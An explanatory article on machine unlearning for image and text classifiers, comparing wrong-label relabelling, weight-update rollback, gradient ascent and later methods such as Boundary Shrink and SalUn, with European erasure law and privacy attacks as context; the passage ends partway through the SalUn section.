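# Unlearning sensitive data by training on wrong labels, reversing recorded updates, or unrolling SGD

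## What it means to remove an example from a trained network

Machine unlearning is the removal of chosen training examples' influence from a machine-learning model. Usually, someone whose photograph or medical record helped train the model has withdrawn consent and asked for its removal. The one undisputed method for a neural network is to discard the model and train a new one on the remaining data. This takes about as much computation as the original training, so researchers have looked for shortcuts. Judging a shortcut requires understanding how training on an example changes a network.

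### How an example gets into the weights

A neural network for classification takes an input, such as an image, and returns a probability for each possible category. Its output depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. ResNet18, an image classifier used in many unlearning experiments, has about 11 million of them.

Training starts from random weights and adjusts them until the probabilities fit the labels in the training data. The standard measure of misfit is the cross-entropy loss. For an input $x$ and $c$ categories it is

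$$L = -\sum_{i=1}^{c} y_i \log M(x)_i$$

where $M(x)_i$ is the probability that the network gives to category $i$, and $y_i$ is 1 for the correct category and 0 for the rest. All terms but one vanish, so the loss is just minus the logarithm of the probability on the correct label. A network that puts 90% on the right answer has a loss of about 0.1. At 1% the loss is about 4.6.

No formula gives the best weights directly, so training goes downhill in small steps. Mini-batch stochastic gradient descent (SGD) takes a small batch of examples, computes the gradient of the loss on that batch (the direction in which the loss rises fastest as the weights change) and moves the weights the opposite way:

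$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta \, \nabla L(w_t; b_t)$$

Here $w_t$ is the weights at step $t$, $b_t$ is the batch, and $\eta$ is the learning rate, which scales the step. An epoch is one pass through the training set. MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 60,000 training images, so with batches of 100 an epoch takes 600 steps. Ten epochs take 6,000 steps, and each image is used in ten of those steps.

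Suppose the owner now deletes one of those images from the disk. The weights don't change. They equal the starting weights plus the sum of 6,000 updates, and ten of those updates contain a contribution from the deleted image. The image also influenced updates from later batches that didn't contain it, because every update after its first appearance began from weights it had already shifted. In its guidance for AI developers, *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2026), France's data protection regulator, CNIL, similarly describes each piece of data's contribution to the model as "diffuse" and notes that methods for tracing it are still a matter of research.

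### Exact and approximate unlearning

The examples to remove form the forget set, and the other training examples form the retain set. In class deletion, the forget set is every example of one category, such as every handwritten 3. In example deletion, it consists of particular records whose categories remain. A request from one individual usually means example deletion, but in a face-recognition network with one category per person, removing a person removes a class.

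The standard for unlearning is a retrained model, meaning one trained from scratch on only the retain set. Retraining can produce many different models, because the starting weights and the order of the batches vary from run to run, and even with both fixed, rounding errors can lead to different final weights. *Unrolling SGD* (Thudi, Deza and colleagues, 2021) therefore defines unlearning in terms of distributions. Let $\mathcal{H}_D$ be the distribution of models that a training procedure can return from the full dataset $D$, and $\mathcal{H}_{D'}$ the distribution it can return from the retain set $D'$. An unlearning procedure takes a model from $\mathcal{H}_D$ and alters it. Unlearning is exact if the altered models have the distribution $\mathcal{H}_{D'}$, so that no test could distinguish them from retrained ones. Approximate unlearning requires only that their distribution be close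 to $\mathcal{H}_{D'}$.

An unlearned model can be compared with a retrained one by its weights or only by its outputs, and two networks with different weights may behave alike. Comparing whole distributions would take many full training runs, so experimenters tend to compare single models. They measure the distance between the two models' weights, which Thudi and colleagues call the verification error, or they compare how the models behave on the forget set.

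Exact unlearning is sometimes possible without retraining everything. Bourtoule and colleagues' SISA method, from 2019, splits the data into separate parts and trains a sub-model on each. When a deletion request arrives, the owner retrains only the sub-model that used the deleted record. But the owner has to set this up before training, and ends up with an aggregate of smaller models instead of one network.

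### The right accuracy on forgotten examples

When the goal is example deletion, checking whether the network now gets the forgotten examples wrong is usually a bad test of removal. A good image classifier labels most new photographs correctly. The forget set is new to a model retrained without it, so that model should get most of those photographs right.

Foster, Schoepf and Brintrup (2023), in *Fast Machine Unlearning Without Retraining Through Selective Synaptic Dampening*, removed 100 random images from the training data of a ResNet18 network. The images came from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. The original network classified 95.3% of the removed images correctly, and a network retrained without them classified 94.1% correctly. Continued training with wrong labels reduced accuracy on them to 59.0%. Of the four methods compared, this one gave the result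 furthest from the retrained network's, even though such low accuracy can look like the most thorough forgetting.

Class deletion is different because a network trained without rockets or a label for them does not output "rocket". In Foster and colleagues' class-deletion experiments, the retrained models scored 0% on the missing class. The researchers also tested an intermediate case, removing one kind of image from a broader category that remained. A network retrained without rockets still put 10.7% of rocket pictures in the right vehicle category, while one retrained without pictures of the sea classified 91.5% of those correctly, presumably because other images in the category resemble them. The correct accuracy on removed images can therefore lie almost anywhere between 0% and 100%, and finding it requires a retrained model.

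Overshooting can also reveal the unlearning to an attacker. Foster and colleagues cite an example from earlier work by Chundawat and colleagues, in which a network that can recognise other aircraft labels a Boeing as a mushroom. No ordinary gap in the training data would produce such an error, so an attacker who notices it learns that somebody tampered with how the network treats that image. Researchers call this the Streisand effect.

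For small networks, a retrained reference model is easy to obtain. Foster and colleagues' ResNet18 retraining runs took about five to thirty minutes each, so an owner with an occasional removal request could simply retrain. The practical case for approximate methods depends on much larger models, where checking the result against a retrained model is also much harder.

### Two ways of getting information back out

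In a membership inference attack, an attacker uses a model's behaviour to infer whether an example was in its training data. This works because networks generally do better on their training examples than on new ones. In the version used in *Amnesiac Machine Learning* (Graves, Nagisetty and Ganesh, 2020), the attacker trains sixteen "shadow models" on data similar to the target's. The attacker knows which examples went into each shadow model, and so can label its output probabilities as coming from members or non-members. The attacker then trains a small classifier for each category to tell the two apart, and applies it to the target network's outputs. Before any deletion, this attack identified 97% of the targeted training examples. If a network predicts bankruptcy risk, for example, learning that someone's record was in the training data may reveal that person's financial history.

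Thudi and colleagues point out that the attack raises false alarms, which weakens it as a test of removal because a retrained model need not score zero. In Foster and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment, the attack flagged 76% of the forget set as training data on the original network and 74% on the retrained one, which had never used those images. An attack that barely distinguishes the two networks offers little evidence about whether the images' influence was removed. Training on wrong labels pushed the rate down to 25%, which moved the network away from the retrained reference.

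A model inversion attack reconstructs what a category looks like. The attacker, who needs access to the weights, chooses a category and starts from a blank or slightly noisy image. Keeping the weights fixed, the attacker then uses gradient steps to change the pixels and lower the loss for that category. After many steps, the image approaches what the network has learned as typical of the category. Graves and colleagues obtained usable pictures from ResNet18, a type of network on which earlier researchers had thought the attack would not work, by starting from noise and cleaning up the image every 500 to 1,000 steps. They found no good way to score the pictures and judged them by eye. Because inversion recovers a category rather than an individual record, it is mainly relevant to class deletion.

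Keeping the weights secret is only a partial defence against either attack, because an attacker can often copy a network's behaviour by querying it and then attack the copy. Graves and colleagues also warn that resistance to the two attacks does not measure how much information a network retains about the deleted data.

### What European law asks for

Much of the work on unlearning cites Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016). The article obliges whoever controls personal data to erase them "without undue delay" at the person's request if one of six grounds applies, such as withdrawn consent or unlawful processing. Five exceptions cover such things as freedom of expression, legal claims and some scientific research. The article does not mention trained models or require retraining,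 although Zhang, Nakamura and colleagues (2024) write in a survey of unlearning that it requires machine-learning applications to delete the data and retrain.

Whether the duty applies to a model depends on whether the model itself contains personal data. The Irish regulator put that question to the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which coordinates the national authorities. *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), the EDPB's response, concludes that the answer varies by model. Personal data may remain "absorbed" in the parameters even if nobody designed the model to reproduce them. A model counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of obtaining such data, by direct extraction or through queries, is insignificant, considering all the means that someone is reasonably likely to use. The EDPB adds that passing tests against known attacks is evidence of resistance only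 to those attacks.

If a developer has processed data unlawfully, the authorities can order the developer to erase part of the dataset. If that is impossible, they can order the developer to erase the whole dataset or the model, provided the measure is proportionate. The opinion lists unlearning techniques among the optional safeguards.

CNIL's guidance of January 2026 applies the right to erasure to every model that is not anonymous, which in CNIL's view generally includes large language models built on public sources. It gives developers considerable discretion, since what they must do depends on the sensitivity of the data and the cost of the remedy. It notes that retraining is expensive and delicate and that output filters are imperfect. An earlier version, *Respect and facilitate the exercise of data subjects' rights* (2024), was firmer and said developers should consider retraining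 whenever it is not disproportionate. They could collect requests and retrain periodically, provided they met the one-month response deadline, which they could extend by two months.

The EDPB's *2025 Coordinated Enforcement Action* (2026) returned to Article 17 with a survey of 764 organisations. None of the seven recurring problems it lists concerns trained models, but one is related. Some organisations anonymise data instead of deleting them, and some of these only mask part of the record, which does not meet the GDPR's requirements. Approximate unlearning raises a similar question about how much may remain, and the EDPB's opinion gives an answer little more precise than "insignificant".

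### Three methods and their confusing names

Relabelling gives the forget-set examples wrong labels and continues training. Amnesiac rollback uses a record of the weight updates made during training to subtract from the final weights the updates of every batch that held a forget-set example. Single-gradient correction, which Thudi and colleagues derived from a Taylor expansion of SGD, adds a multiple of the forgotten example's gradient back to the final weights. All three methods are approximate. An owner can follow any of them with repair training, which is brief training on the retain set to restore lost accuracy.

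Papers use "amnesiac" for two different methods. Graves and colleagues introduced both relabelling and rollback in the same paper, calling relabelling simply "unlearning" and rollback "amnesiac unlearning". Thudi and colleagues also use "amnesiac" for rollback. Foster and colleagues use it for relabelling. They state that their "amnesiac" method assigns random incorrect labels to the forget set and then trains further, and they consider only methods that need no preparation during the original training, which rules out rollback. The 59.0% above comes from their "amnesiac" column, so it is evidence about relabelling, not rollback. An "amnesiac" column in another benchmark could refer to either method, so readers need to check which one it reports.

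The term "retraining" needs the same care. Graves and colleagues' "naive retraining" baseline continues training the existing network without the sensitive data, in the hope that the old learning fades. The membership attack still succeeds on 97% of its targets before the first epoch of this retraining, which would not happen with a fresh network. Foster and colleagues call the same procedure fine-tuning and list it separately from retraining from scratch. Graves and colleagues' comparisons include no model retrained from scratch, so they cannot show how close relabelling or rollback comes to one.

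## Continuing training with wrong labels

Relabelling needs only a trained network and its training data, so an owner can use it even if nobody planned for deletions when the network was first trained. Graves and colleagues say the goal is to "muddy the model's understanding" of the sensitive data.

### The procedure

For class deletion, the owner replaces the label of every example in the unwanted class with a wrong label picked at random. One handwritten 3 might be relabeled as a 7 and the next as a 0. The pictures and the rest of the training set stay the same. The owner then continues training the existing network on this modified dataset for a small number of iterations.

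To delete individual examples, the owner replaces each chosen record in the training set with a few copies, each given a randomly selected wrong label. Graves and colleagues don't explain the copies, but they probably help because a single record has little effect in a large dataset. One MNIST image contributes to only one of the 600 updates in an epoch, while five copies can contribute to five. The copies can also have different wrong labels, so that no single wrong answer dominates.

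The owner chooses the number of copies and the length of the training. In Graves and colleagues' CIFAR-100 test, the model correctly classified almost none of the target data after five epochs.

The owner has to keep the sensitive data until this training ends and use them in new updates after the person has asked for their removal. Graves and colleagues concede that keeping a copy may matter legally, but answer that the training fits easily within the one-month deadline.

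### How a wrong label lowers the right answer

The last layer of a classifier produces one raw score for each category, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits $z$ into probabilities:

$$p_j = \frac{e^{z_j}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

Raising one logit raises the probability of that category and lowers all the others. Let $y$ now stand for an example's true category and $y'$ for the wrong label. The cross-entropy loss on the relabelled example is

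$$L = -\log p_{y'} = -z_{y'} + \log \sum_k e^{z_k}$$

The derivative of the second term with respect to $z_j$ is $p_j$. The first term contributes $-1$ for the wrong label's logit and nothing for the rest. Writing $e_{y'}$ for the vector with a 1 in position $y'$ and zeros elsewhere, the gradient is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z} = p - e_{y'}$$

SGD moves against the gradient. It therefore pushes the true category's logit down with a strength of $p_y$ and the wrong label's logit up with a strength of $1 - p_{y'}$, as Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *FaLW*, also derive. (SGD really adjusts weights, and the logits move as a consequence, but this gradient sets the direction.)

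With $c$ categories, each of the $c-1$ wrong labels is equally likely. Averaged over them, the gradient becomes

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial L}{\partial z}\right] = p - \frac{\mathbf{1} - e_y}{c-1}$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector of ones. Take ten categories and a network that puts 99% on the true one, with the last 1% spread evenly over the other nine. The gradient on the true logit is 0.99. On each of the others it is $0.0011 - 0.1111$, or about $-0.11$. An average step thus lowers the true logit by 0.99 times the step size and raises each of the nine others by 0.11 times the step size. The more confident the network is about a training example, the harder relabelling pushes against it.

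### Comparison with gradient ascent

Gradient ascent is another way to make a network worse on chosen examples. It keeps the correct labels but reverses the direction of training, so the loss on those examples rises. The gradient of the loss with respect to the logits is $p - e_y$, and adding it to the logits lowers the correct label's logit in proportion to $1 - p_y$. When the network is almost certain of the correct label, both the loss and its gradient are close to zero, so reversing the gradient has little effect. In the ten-category example, $1 - p_y$ is 0.01, which makes the push 99 times weaker than with relabelling.

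The balance shifts as the network becomes less certain:

| Probability on the true label | Downward push from relabelling | Downward push from gradient ascent |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.99 |

If the logits could move freely and the nine wrong categories stayed equally likely, relabelling would lower the network's probability for the original label from 99% to 90% about 37 times as fast as gradient ascent at the same small learning rate.

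The two methods also lead to different predictions. Relabelling minimises the average of $-\log p_j$ over the nine wrong categories. This average starts at about 6.8 in the example and approaches its minimum of $\log 9$, or about 2.2, as the true category's probability goes to 0 and each of the others goes to 1/9. The push shrinks as the average nears that minimum. Under gradient ascent, the loss can grow without limit. Every further tenfold drop in the true category's probability adds 2.3 to the loss, and the push grows towards its maximum of 1. Ascent also raises each wrong logit in proportion to that category's current probability, so the leading wrong category gains the most and the network moves towards a confident wrong answer. *Sharpness-Aware Machine Unlearning* (Tang and Khanna, 2025) draws the same distinction, with random labels intended to produce random guessing and ascent encouraging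 misclassification.

The even split over nine categories assumes that the wrong labels keep changing. Tang and Khanna describe a version that draws new labels every epoch, but in Graves and colleagues' procedure the owner assigns them once. With one fixed wrong label and enough training, a network could memorise that label and predict it confidently for the example. Three copies of the example with three different wrong labels would lead it towards a probability of one third for each. The even split is probably a fair description of a short run over thousands of similar images, because the network has little time to memorise individual labels.

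Gradient ascent has no optimum, but it can still be useful if it stops almost at once. *Provable Unlearning with Gradient Ascent on Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2025) proves that, for linear models and two-layer networks, a single ascent step of the right size on one forgotten example gives a model that nearly meets the conditions that retraining on the retain set would lead to. Single-gradient correction is a step of this kind. The proof assumes that the training examples are nearly at right angles to one another, so a step on one hardly affects the rest. Photographs of the same kind of object violate that assumption, at least in the features that a network computes from them.

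### When to stop

A network at the optimum of relabelling is a poor imitation of a retrained model. In example deletion, the retrained model usually still classifies the deleted photographs correctly, whereas the relabelled network would put almost no probability on their correct labels. In *Reference-Guided Machine Unlearning*, Mirlach, Laguna and Vogt (2026) deleted a random half of their CIFAR-10 images, and even then the retrained networks classified 90.9% of the deleted images correctly.

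The owner would therefore have to stop part of the way down, but the method gives no way to tell where. Suppose a retrained model would put 90% on the true label of a deleted photograph. Relabelling starts at 99%, and when it reaches 90% the push is still 0.90, almost as strong as at the start, so the probability keeps falling. Yu and colleagues call this over-forgetting, which they define as a true-label probability lower than the retrained model's by more than a small margin. They argue that any method working from the forget set alone is prone to it, because it has no natural stopping point. To stop at the retrained model's output, the owner would have to know that output, and so would already have the retrained model.

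In class deletion, relabelling correctly brings the deleted class's probability to zero, but it wrongly divides the remaining probability among the other classes. A network that had never learned the digit 9 would presumably mistake many handwritten 9s for 4s or 7s, and few for 6s. Goel and Sridhar (2025), in *Delete and Retain*, found a similar pattern in classifiers that sort documents by topic. Instead of relabelling, they used a method that switches off the deleted topic's output and largely preserves the original ranking of the others. On 88% to 90% of the test documents from the deleted topic, this method chose the same replacement label as a retrained classifier. One of their three datasets has 20 topics, so a uniform guess among the remaining 19 would agree about 5% of the time.

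Relabelling can also remove too little. Foster and colleagues' relabelled network overshot on CIFAR-10, but Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, found the opposite error when they deleted half of the "couch" pictures from CIFAR-100. Their relabelled networks still recognised 73.2% of the deleted couches, compared with 47.4% for the retrained networks, averaged over five runs. So the direction of the error depends on the task and the settings, and an owner without a retrained model can't tell from the method itself which error has occurred.

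A single stopping point may not suit every example. Yu and colleagues tested SalUn, a method based on relabelling that updates only the weights most relevant to the forget set. In their forget sets, most examples came from a few categories, as they might in one customer's shopping history. SalUn typically forgot too little in the large categories and too much in the small ones. Stopping earlier would have made it forget even less in the large categories, and stopping later would have made it forget even more in the small ones.

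### Labels drawn from every category

In some versions of relabelling, the new label can be any category, including the true one. *Forget or Fine-tune?* (2026) defines relabelling this way, while *Parameter Efficient Machine Unlearning on Hybrid Resistive Memory based Compute-in-Memory Accelerators* (2026) excludes the true label, as Graves and colleagues do. Both versions go by names such as "random labels".

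The average gradient is now $p - \mathbf{1}/c$. With ten categories, one draw in ten returns the correct label, so the push on the true logit falls from 0.99 to 0.89. The optimum is a uniform output with 10% on every category, including the true one. In class deletion, this leaves 10% of the probability on a category that a retrained model would never output. In example deletion, the uniform output is almost as far from a typical retrained model's output as the optimum when the true label is excluded from the draw.

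Whether the random labels can include the true one matters most when there are only two categories. If the true label is excluded, only one wrong label is left, and training pushes the model toward a confident wrong answer. Drawing from both labels makes the model completely uncertain instead. Dolgova and Stich proved this second result for logistic regression, a linear model for two categories, with new random labels at every step. In the long run, the model's average logit on every retained example goes to zero, which means a 50% chance of either category, regardless of what a retrained model would predict.

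### Damage to similar examples

Wrong labels also change the network's answers on examples that nobody asked it to forget. The reason is easiest to see in a linear classifier such as Goel and Sridhar's, where the logits are a weight matrix $W$ times the input features $x$. The gradient of the loss on a relabelled example $x_f$ with respect to $W$ is $(p - e_{y'})\,x_f^\top$. One SGD step with learning rate $\eta$ therefore changes the logits of any other example $x_q$ by

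$$-\eta \, (x_f^\top x_q)\,(p - e_{y'})$$

The factor $x_f^\top x_q$ measures how similar the two examples are. It is zero if they have nothing in common, and the prediction for $x_q$ then doesn't change. If they are nearly identical, $x_q$ is pushed towards the wrong label almost as much as $x_f$. The last layer of a deep network works the same way, with the features computed by the earlier layers in place of the raw input.

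Dolgova and Stich worked out the accumulated effect for logistic regression with at least as many features as examples. They assume that the original and the retrained model both fit their training data exactly. If relabelling uses only the forget set, and training doesn't also shrink the weights (a common addition called weight decay), then the logit of a retained example $x_q$ ends up away from its retrained value by

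$$\alpha_q^\top \left(z_T^{(F)} - z_0^{(F)}\right)$$

The bracketed term is the change in the forgotten examples' logits over $T$ steps. The coefficients $\alpha_q$ describe the part of $x_q$ that a combination of the forgotten examples can reproduce. Relabelling therefore harms the model's predictions on a retained example more when that example is more similar to the forgotten examples and when their logits have changed more.

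Their experiments on deep networks are consistent with this. After they used random labels to delete the digit 9 from MNIST, accuracy fell further below the retrained model's on digits whose internal representations were closer to that of the 9. In the CIFAR-100 experiment, the relabelled network's accuracy was 88.2% on the retained couches, against 99.7% after retraining, and 94.6% on the whole retain set, against 99.9%. It had thus forgotten too little of the deleted couches and too much of the retained ones. On couches from the test set, however, its accuracy was 50.2%, almost the same as the retrained networks' 49.6%. Gradient ascent did better than relabelling on the retain set as a whole, at 98.6%, but much worse on couches, at 66.6% for the retained ones and 31.0% for those in the test set.

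The choice of wrong label can add to the damage. *Robust Machine Unlearning for Quantized Neural Networks via Adaptive Gradient Reweighting* (2025) gives the example of relabelling an image unrelated to cars as "car". The update can then point in a very different direction from one made with the original label, which makes the network lose knowledge it should keep. Later methods choose more plausible targets for this reason.

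### Why the retain set takes part

The usual remedy is to train on the retain set at the same time. Graves and colleagues' procedure does this from the start, since the modified dataset contains all the retained examples with their correct labels. *Parameter Efficient Machine Unlearning* writes the combination as a single objective, in which $\tilde D_f$ is the relabelled forget set, $D_r$ is the retain set and $\ell$ is the loss on one example:

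$$\frac{1}{|\tilde D_f|}\sum_{(x,y') \in \tilde D_f} \ell(x, y') \;+\; \lambda \, \frac{1}{|D_r|}\sum_{(x,y) \in D_r} \ell(x, y)$$

The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the retained examples count. If it is zero, nothing counteracts the wrong labels. As it grows, the correctly labelled couches in the retain set make the network more likely to answer "couch" for all couches, including the deleted ones. This is desirable up to a point, because a retrained model would also recognise many of the deleted couches.

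Pooling the forget set with the remaining data implicitly sets its weight. If 100 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images are relabelled, the forget set supplies one training example in 500. In the objective above with $\lambda = 1$, the same 100 images carry as much weight as all the others together. This difference in weighting could explain some of the disagreement between published results for relabelling, which range from heavy overshoot to no visible forgetting.

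Even in theory, training on retain data can't always undo the effects of wrong labels. Dolgova and Stich extended their analysis to random labels combined with correct training on the full retain set, run to convergence with vanishing weight decay. The average logits on the retained training examples then return to the values they would have in a retrained model. The logits on a new input may still differ from the retrained model's if part of the input resembles the forgotten examples in a way that no retained example does. The random labels still determine the answer for that part. More training on the retain set would not remove this error, and Dolgova and Stich conclude that the labels on the forget set have to change.

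Larger deletions can leave a model much less accurate on the remaining data. When Goel and Sridhar relabelled a whole topic and trained on the modified collection, accuracy on the remaining topics was 83% to 88% across three datasets, compared with 94% to 98% for retrained classifiers. *Are We Truly Forgetting?* (2025) reports a much larger drop after removing 100 randomly chosen categories from an image classifier. Training with random labels left accuracy on the retained training images at 14.3%, compared with 76.0% for a retrained network. Removal was also incomplete, as the network still classified 6.3% of the images from the deleted categories correctly.

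### Earlier use as a baseline, and the Streisand effect

Random labels appeared in the unlearning literature before Graves and colleagues proposed them. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net* (Golatkar, Achille and Soatto, 2019) compared its own method, which adds carefully shaped noise to the weights, with four simple baselines. One baseline randomly resampled the labels of the forget set and continued training on the whole dataset. Another used gradient ascent on the forget set.

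They tested a small image classifier on ten categories. After 100 CIFAR-10 images were deleted from one category, a retrained network misclassified 19.3% of those images, while the network trained on random labels misclassified none. A plausible cause is that the 100 images were diluted among 50,000. When the deleted images were 100 photographs of one of ten celebrities, the error rates were 15.3% after retraining and 6.0% with random labels.

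When Golatkar and colleagues deleted a whole category, the retrained network necessarily got every image in it wrong. Training on random labels produced error rates of 88.1% on CIFAR-10 and 90.2% on the celebrities. Guessing uniformly among ten categories would give 90%, so these networks had apparently come close to the uniform optimum. They also quickly regained perfect accuracy on the forgotten data when trained on it again, which the researchers took as a sign that the information was still in the weights.

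Golatkar and colleagues then looked at how certain the networks were, measured by the entropy of the output:

$$H(p) = -\sum_j p_j \log p_j$$

The entropy of a network's prediction is zero when it puts all its probability on one category and reaches its maximum, $\log 10$ or about 2.3, when it spreads the probability evenly over ten. The original network's predictions had similar entropy on the forget set and on the rest of its training data. A retrained network's predictions on the forget set had higher entropy, with values spread over a range. After training on random labels, the entropies for the forget set clustered around the maximum.

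This is the Streisand effect as first described for unlearning. Ordinary photographs rarely leave a good classifier completely undecided, so an attacker can run a collection of candidate images through the network and pick out those with an entropy near 2.3. Golatkar and colleagues warn that trying to remove the forgotten group may therefore reveal more about it than the original network did.

Excluding the true label from the draw can reveal more to an attacker. At the optimum, the model gives the other nine categories equal probability and the true label none, so the attacker can identify the image's original label. The entropy is then $\log 9$, or about 2.2, which is still conspicuous. Stopping early leaves a fainter trace but may preserve more of the original learning.

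## Other corrupted targets, in classifiers and language models

Random labels don't reflect the mistakes a network would make if it had never seen the deleted data. Later methods still continue training on a deliberately false signal, but they choose it more carefully or limit what it can change.

### The nearest wrong category

Chen, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Boundary Unlearning*, began by examining how a network retrained without a category classifies that category's images. The network assigned most of them to a few specific remaining categories and placed them near the edges of those categories, where predictions are uncertain. Training on random labels does not reproduce either pattern.

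Their method, Boundary Shrink, labels each forgotten image with the wrong category closest to it. To find that category, it moves the pixels one step in the direction that raises the loss on the true label:

$$x' = x + \epsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x, y; w_0)\big)$$

Here $w_0$ is the original weights and $\epsilon$ sets the size of the step. The owner labels each unaltered image $x$ with the original network's prediction for $x'$, then trains on these pairs. Adversarial attacks, which make a classifier err by altering its input almost invisibly, use the same kind of step. Boundary Shrink doesn't need the change to be invisible, so one large step is enough.

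Chen and colleagues deleted one CIFAR-10 category from a small image classifier by training it further on only the forget set. After training with random labels, the network still classified 10.4% of the deleted training images correctly, compared with 5.9% after Boundary Shrink, which uses the nearest wrong label, and 0% after retraining. Accuracy on test images from the other nine categories was 81.8% with random labels, 83.1% with Boundary Shrink and 85.7% after retraining. The entropy of Boundary Shrink's predictions on the deleted images was also closer to the retrained network's, which makes those images less conspicuous.

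A faster variant, Boundary Expanding, skips the search. It adds an eleventh output to the network, trains the network to assign the images being forgotten to that output, and then removes the output. This never pushes an image towards a real category, but the network still classified 9.0% of the images correctly. Boundary Expanding ran about 30 times as fast as retraining, compared with about five times for Boundary Shrink.

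The nearest wrong label is still wrong, so it suits class deletion better than example deletion. *Targeted Unlearning Using Perturbed Sign Gradient Methods With Applications On Medical Images* (2025) builds on the same two steps and lets the owner choose the wrong category that the model should assign to an image. The paper acknowledges that requiring misclassification departs slightly from the standard definition of unlearning. This could matter a good deal for a withdrawn medical scan, because the owner would be training a diagnostic network to make an error that retraining without the scan might never produce.

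### Next-best labels for documents

Goel and Sridhar used random relabelling as the baseline for deleting a whole topic from a document classifier. Their classifier is a logistic regression on word frequencies, simple enough to estimate the effect of retraining directly. Let $g_c$ be the summed gradient of the deleted topic's training documents, and $H$ the matrix of second derivatives of the full loss. At the trained optimum the full gradient is zero, so taking the topic out leaves a gradient of $-g_c$. Changing the weights by $\Delta$ adds about $H\Delta$ to the gradient. Setting the total to zero gives

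$$\Delta = H^{-1} g_c$$

Adding $\Delta$ to the weights therefore approximates retraining. (The paper's final formula subtracts $\Delta$, which contradicts its derivation.) The method, Hessian Reassignment, applies this weight update and then assigns each of the deleted topic's documents to its next-best topic.

The table gives accuracy on the remaining topics, then the success of a membership inference attack on the deleted topic. The attack score is the probability that the attack ranks a random training document above a random unseen one, so random guessing would score 0.5.

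| | 20 Newsgroups | AG News | DBPedia-14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of topics | 20 | 4 | 14 |
| Accuracy, retrained | 93.73% | 95.65% | 98.43% |
| Accuracy, random relabelling | 83.45% | 84.58% | 88.46% |
| Accuracy, Hessian Reassignment | 93.15% | 95.04% | 97.55% |
| Attack score, original model | 0.695 | 0.551 | 0.679 |
| Attack score, random relabelling | 0.553 | 0.518 | 0.523 |
| Attack score, Hessian Reassignment | 0.511 | 0.516 | 0.509 |

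The privacy comparison is less clear than the loss of accuracy. On AG News, the attack barely worked even before the deletion, and the two methods scored almost the same. On 20 Newsgroups, the paper's text gives relabelling a score of roughly 0.65 but its table gives 0.553, so it is unclear whether relabelling removed most of the signal or little of it. Goel and Sridhar also don't report the attack's score against retrained models. On DBPedia-14, Hessian Reassignment took about 53 seconds and retraining about 602, a saving of about nine minutes.

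The next-best label can also become a full set of probabilities. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny (2025), in *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning*, starts by sharing out the deleted category's probability in proportion to the others:

$$q_j = \frac{p_j}{1 - p_y} \quad \text{for } j \neq y$$

The method, Tilted ReWeighting, then shifts this distribution towards the categories most similar to the deleted one and trains the network to match the result. The shift is meant to counter an attack, from the same dissertation, that uses the probability assigned to the deleted category's nearest neighbour. Earlier methods focused on the deleted category's own probability and left an unnatural pattern in the other probabilities. Under this attack on CIFAR-10, the gap between Tilted ReWeighting and retrained models was 46% smaller than the gap for the best earlier method.

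### Outputs copied from an untrained teacher

Chundawat, Tarun and colleagues (2023), in *Can Bad Teaching Induce Forgetting?*, replaced the wrong label with the output of a network that has never learned anything. Their method uses two "teachers", whose outputs serve as targets, and a "student", which starts as a copy of the original network. The competent teacher $T_s$ is the original network itself, and the incompetent teacher $T_d$ has random weights. The loss on an example $x$ is

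$$L(x) = (1-u)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(T_s(x)\,\|\,S(x)\big) + u\,\mathrm{KL}\big(T_d(x)\,\|\,S(x)\big)$$

where $u$ is 1 for the forget set and 0 for the retain set, and $S(x)$ is the student's output. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(a\,\|\,b) = \sum_i a_i \log(a_i/b_i)$, measures how far the distribution $b$ is from $a$, and is zero when they match. The student therefore learns to imitate the random network on forgotten examples and the original network on a small sample of the others.

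This addresses two weaknesses of random labels. No single wrong category becomes the target, and the competent teacher's full output protects the retained predictions better than a label alone might. Chundawat and colleagues tested it by removing one kind of image from a broader category that remained. After unlearning sea pictures, ResNet18 placed 84% of them in the right broader category, compared with 83% after retraining. For rockets, the figures were 2% and 3%. The gap was larger for lamps, at 5% compared with 14%.

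Accuracy, however, depends only on which category the model ranks first. Chundawat and colleagues also measured how closely the student's full output resembles the untrained teacher's, on a scale where 1 means identical. They argue that the student should match the retrained model's score, with the score on ordinary test data as a substitute. For sea pictures, the retrained network scored 0.87 and the student 0.98. If the untrained teacher spreads its probability evenly over the 20 categories, a student output with a score of 0.98 could put about 17% on the correct category and a little over 4% on each of the others. That prediction would count as accurate, but its low confidence would stand out, which is the Streisand effect again.

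Imitating an untrained network also leaves a trace inside the student. *RULER* (2026) adapted the method to a network for tabular records, replacing the competent teacher with true labels. The resulting network passed tests of its outputs at all three sizes of forget set. But when the forget set was 1% of the data, the method moved the forgotten records further from the retained ones inside the network than four other approximate methods did.

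### Random labels on selected weights

Wrong labels damage retained predictions partly because training on them can alter every weight. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *SalUn*, kept the random labels but froze half of the network. They computed the gradient of the ordinary loss on the forget set, with its true labels, and built a mask from the weights where it was largest:

$$m = \mathbf{1}\big[\,|\nabla_w L(w_0; D_f)| \ge \gamma\,\big]$$

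The mask holds a 1 for each weight that may change and a 0 for each frozen one. With the threshold $\gamma$ at the median, half of the weights can change. Each training step then multiplies the gradient of the relabelling loss $L_{\mathrm{RL}}$, which includes the correctly labelled retain set, by the mask:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta \, m \odot \nabla L_{\mathrm{RL}}(w_t)$$

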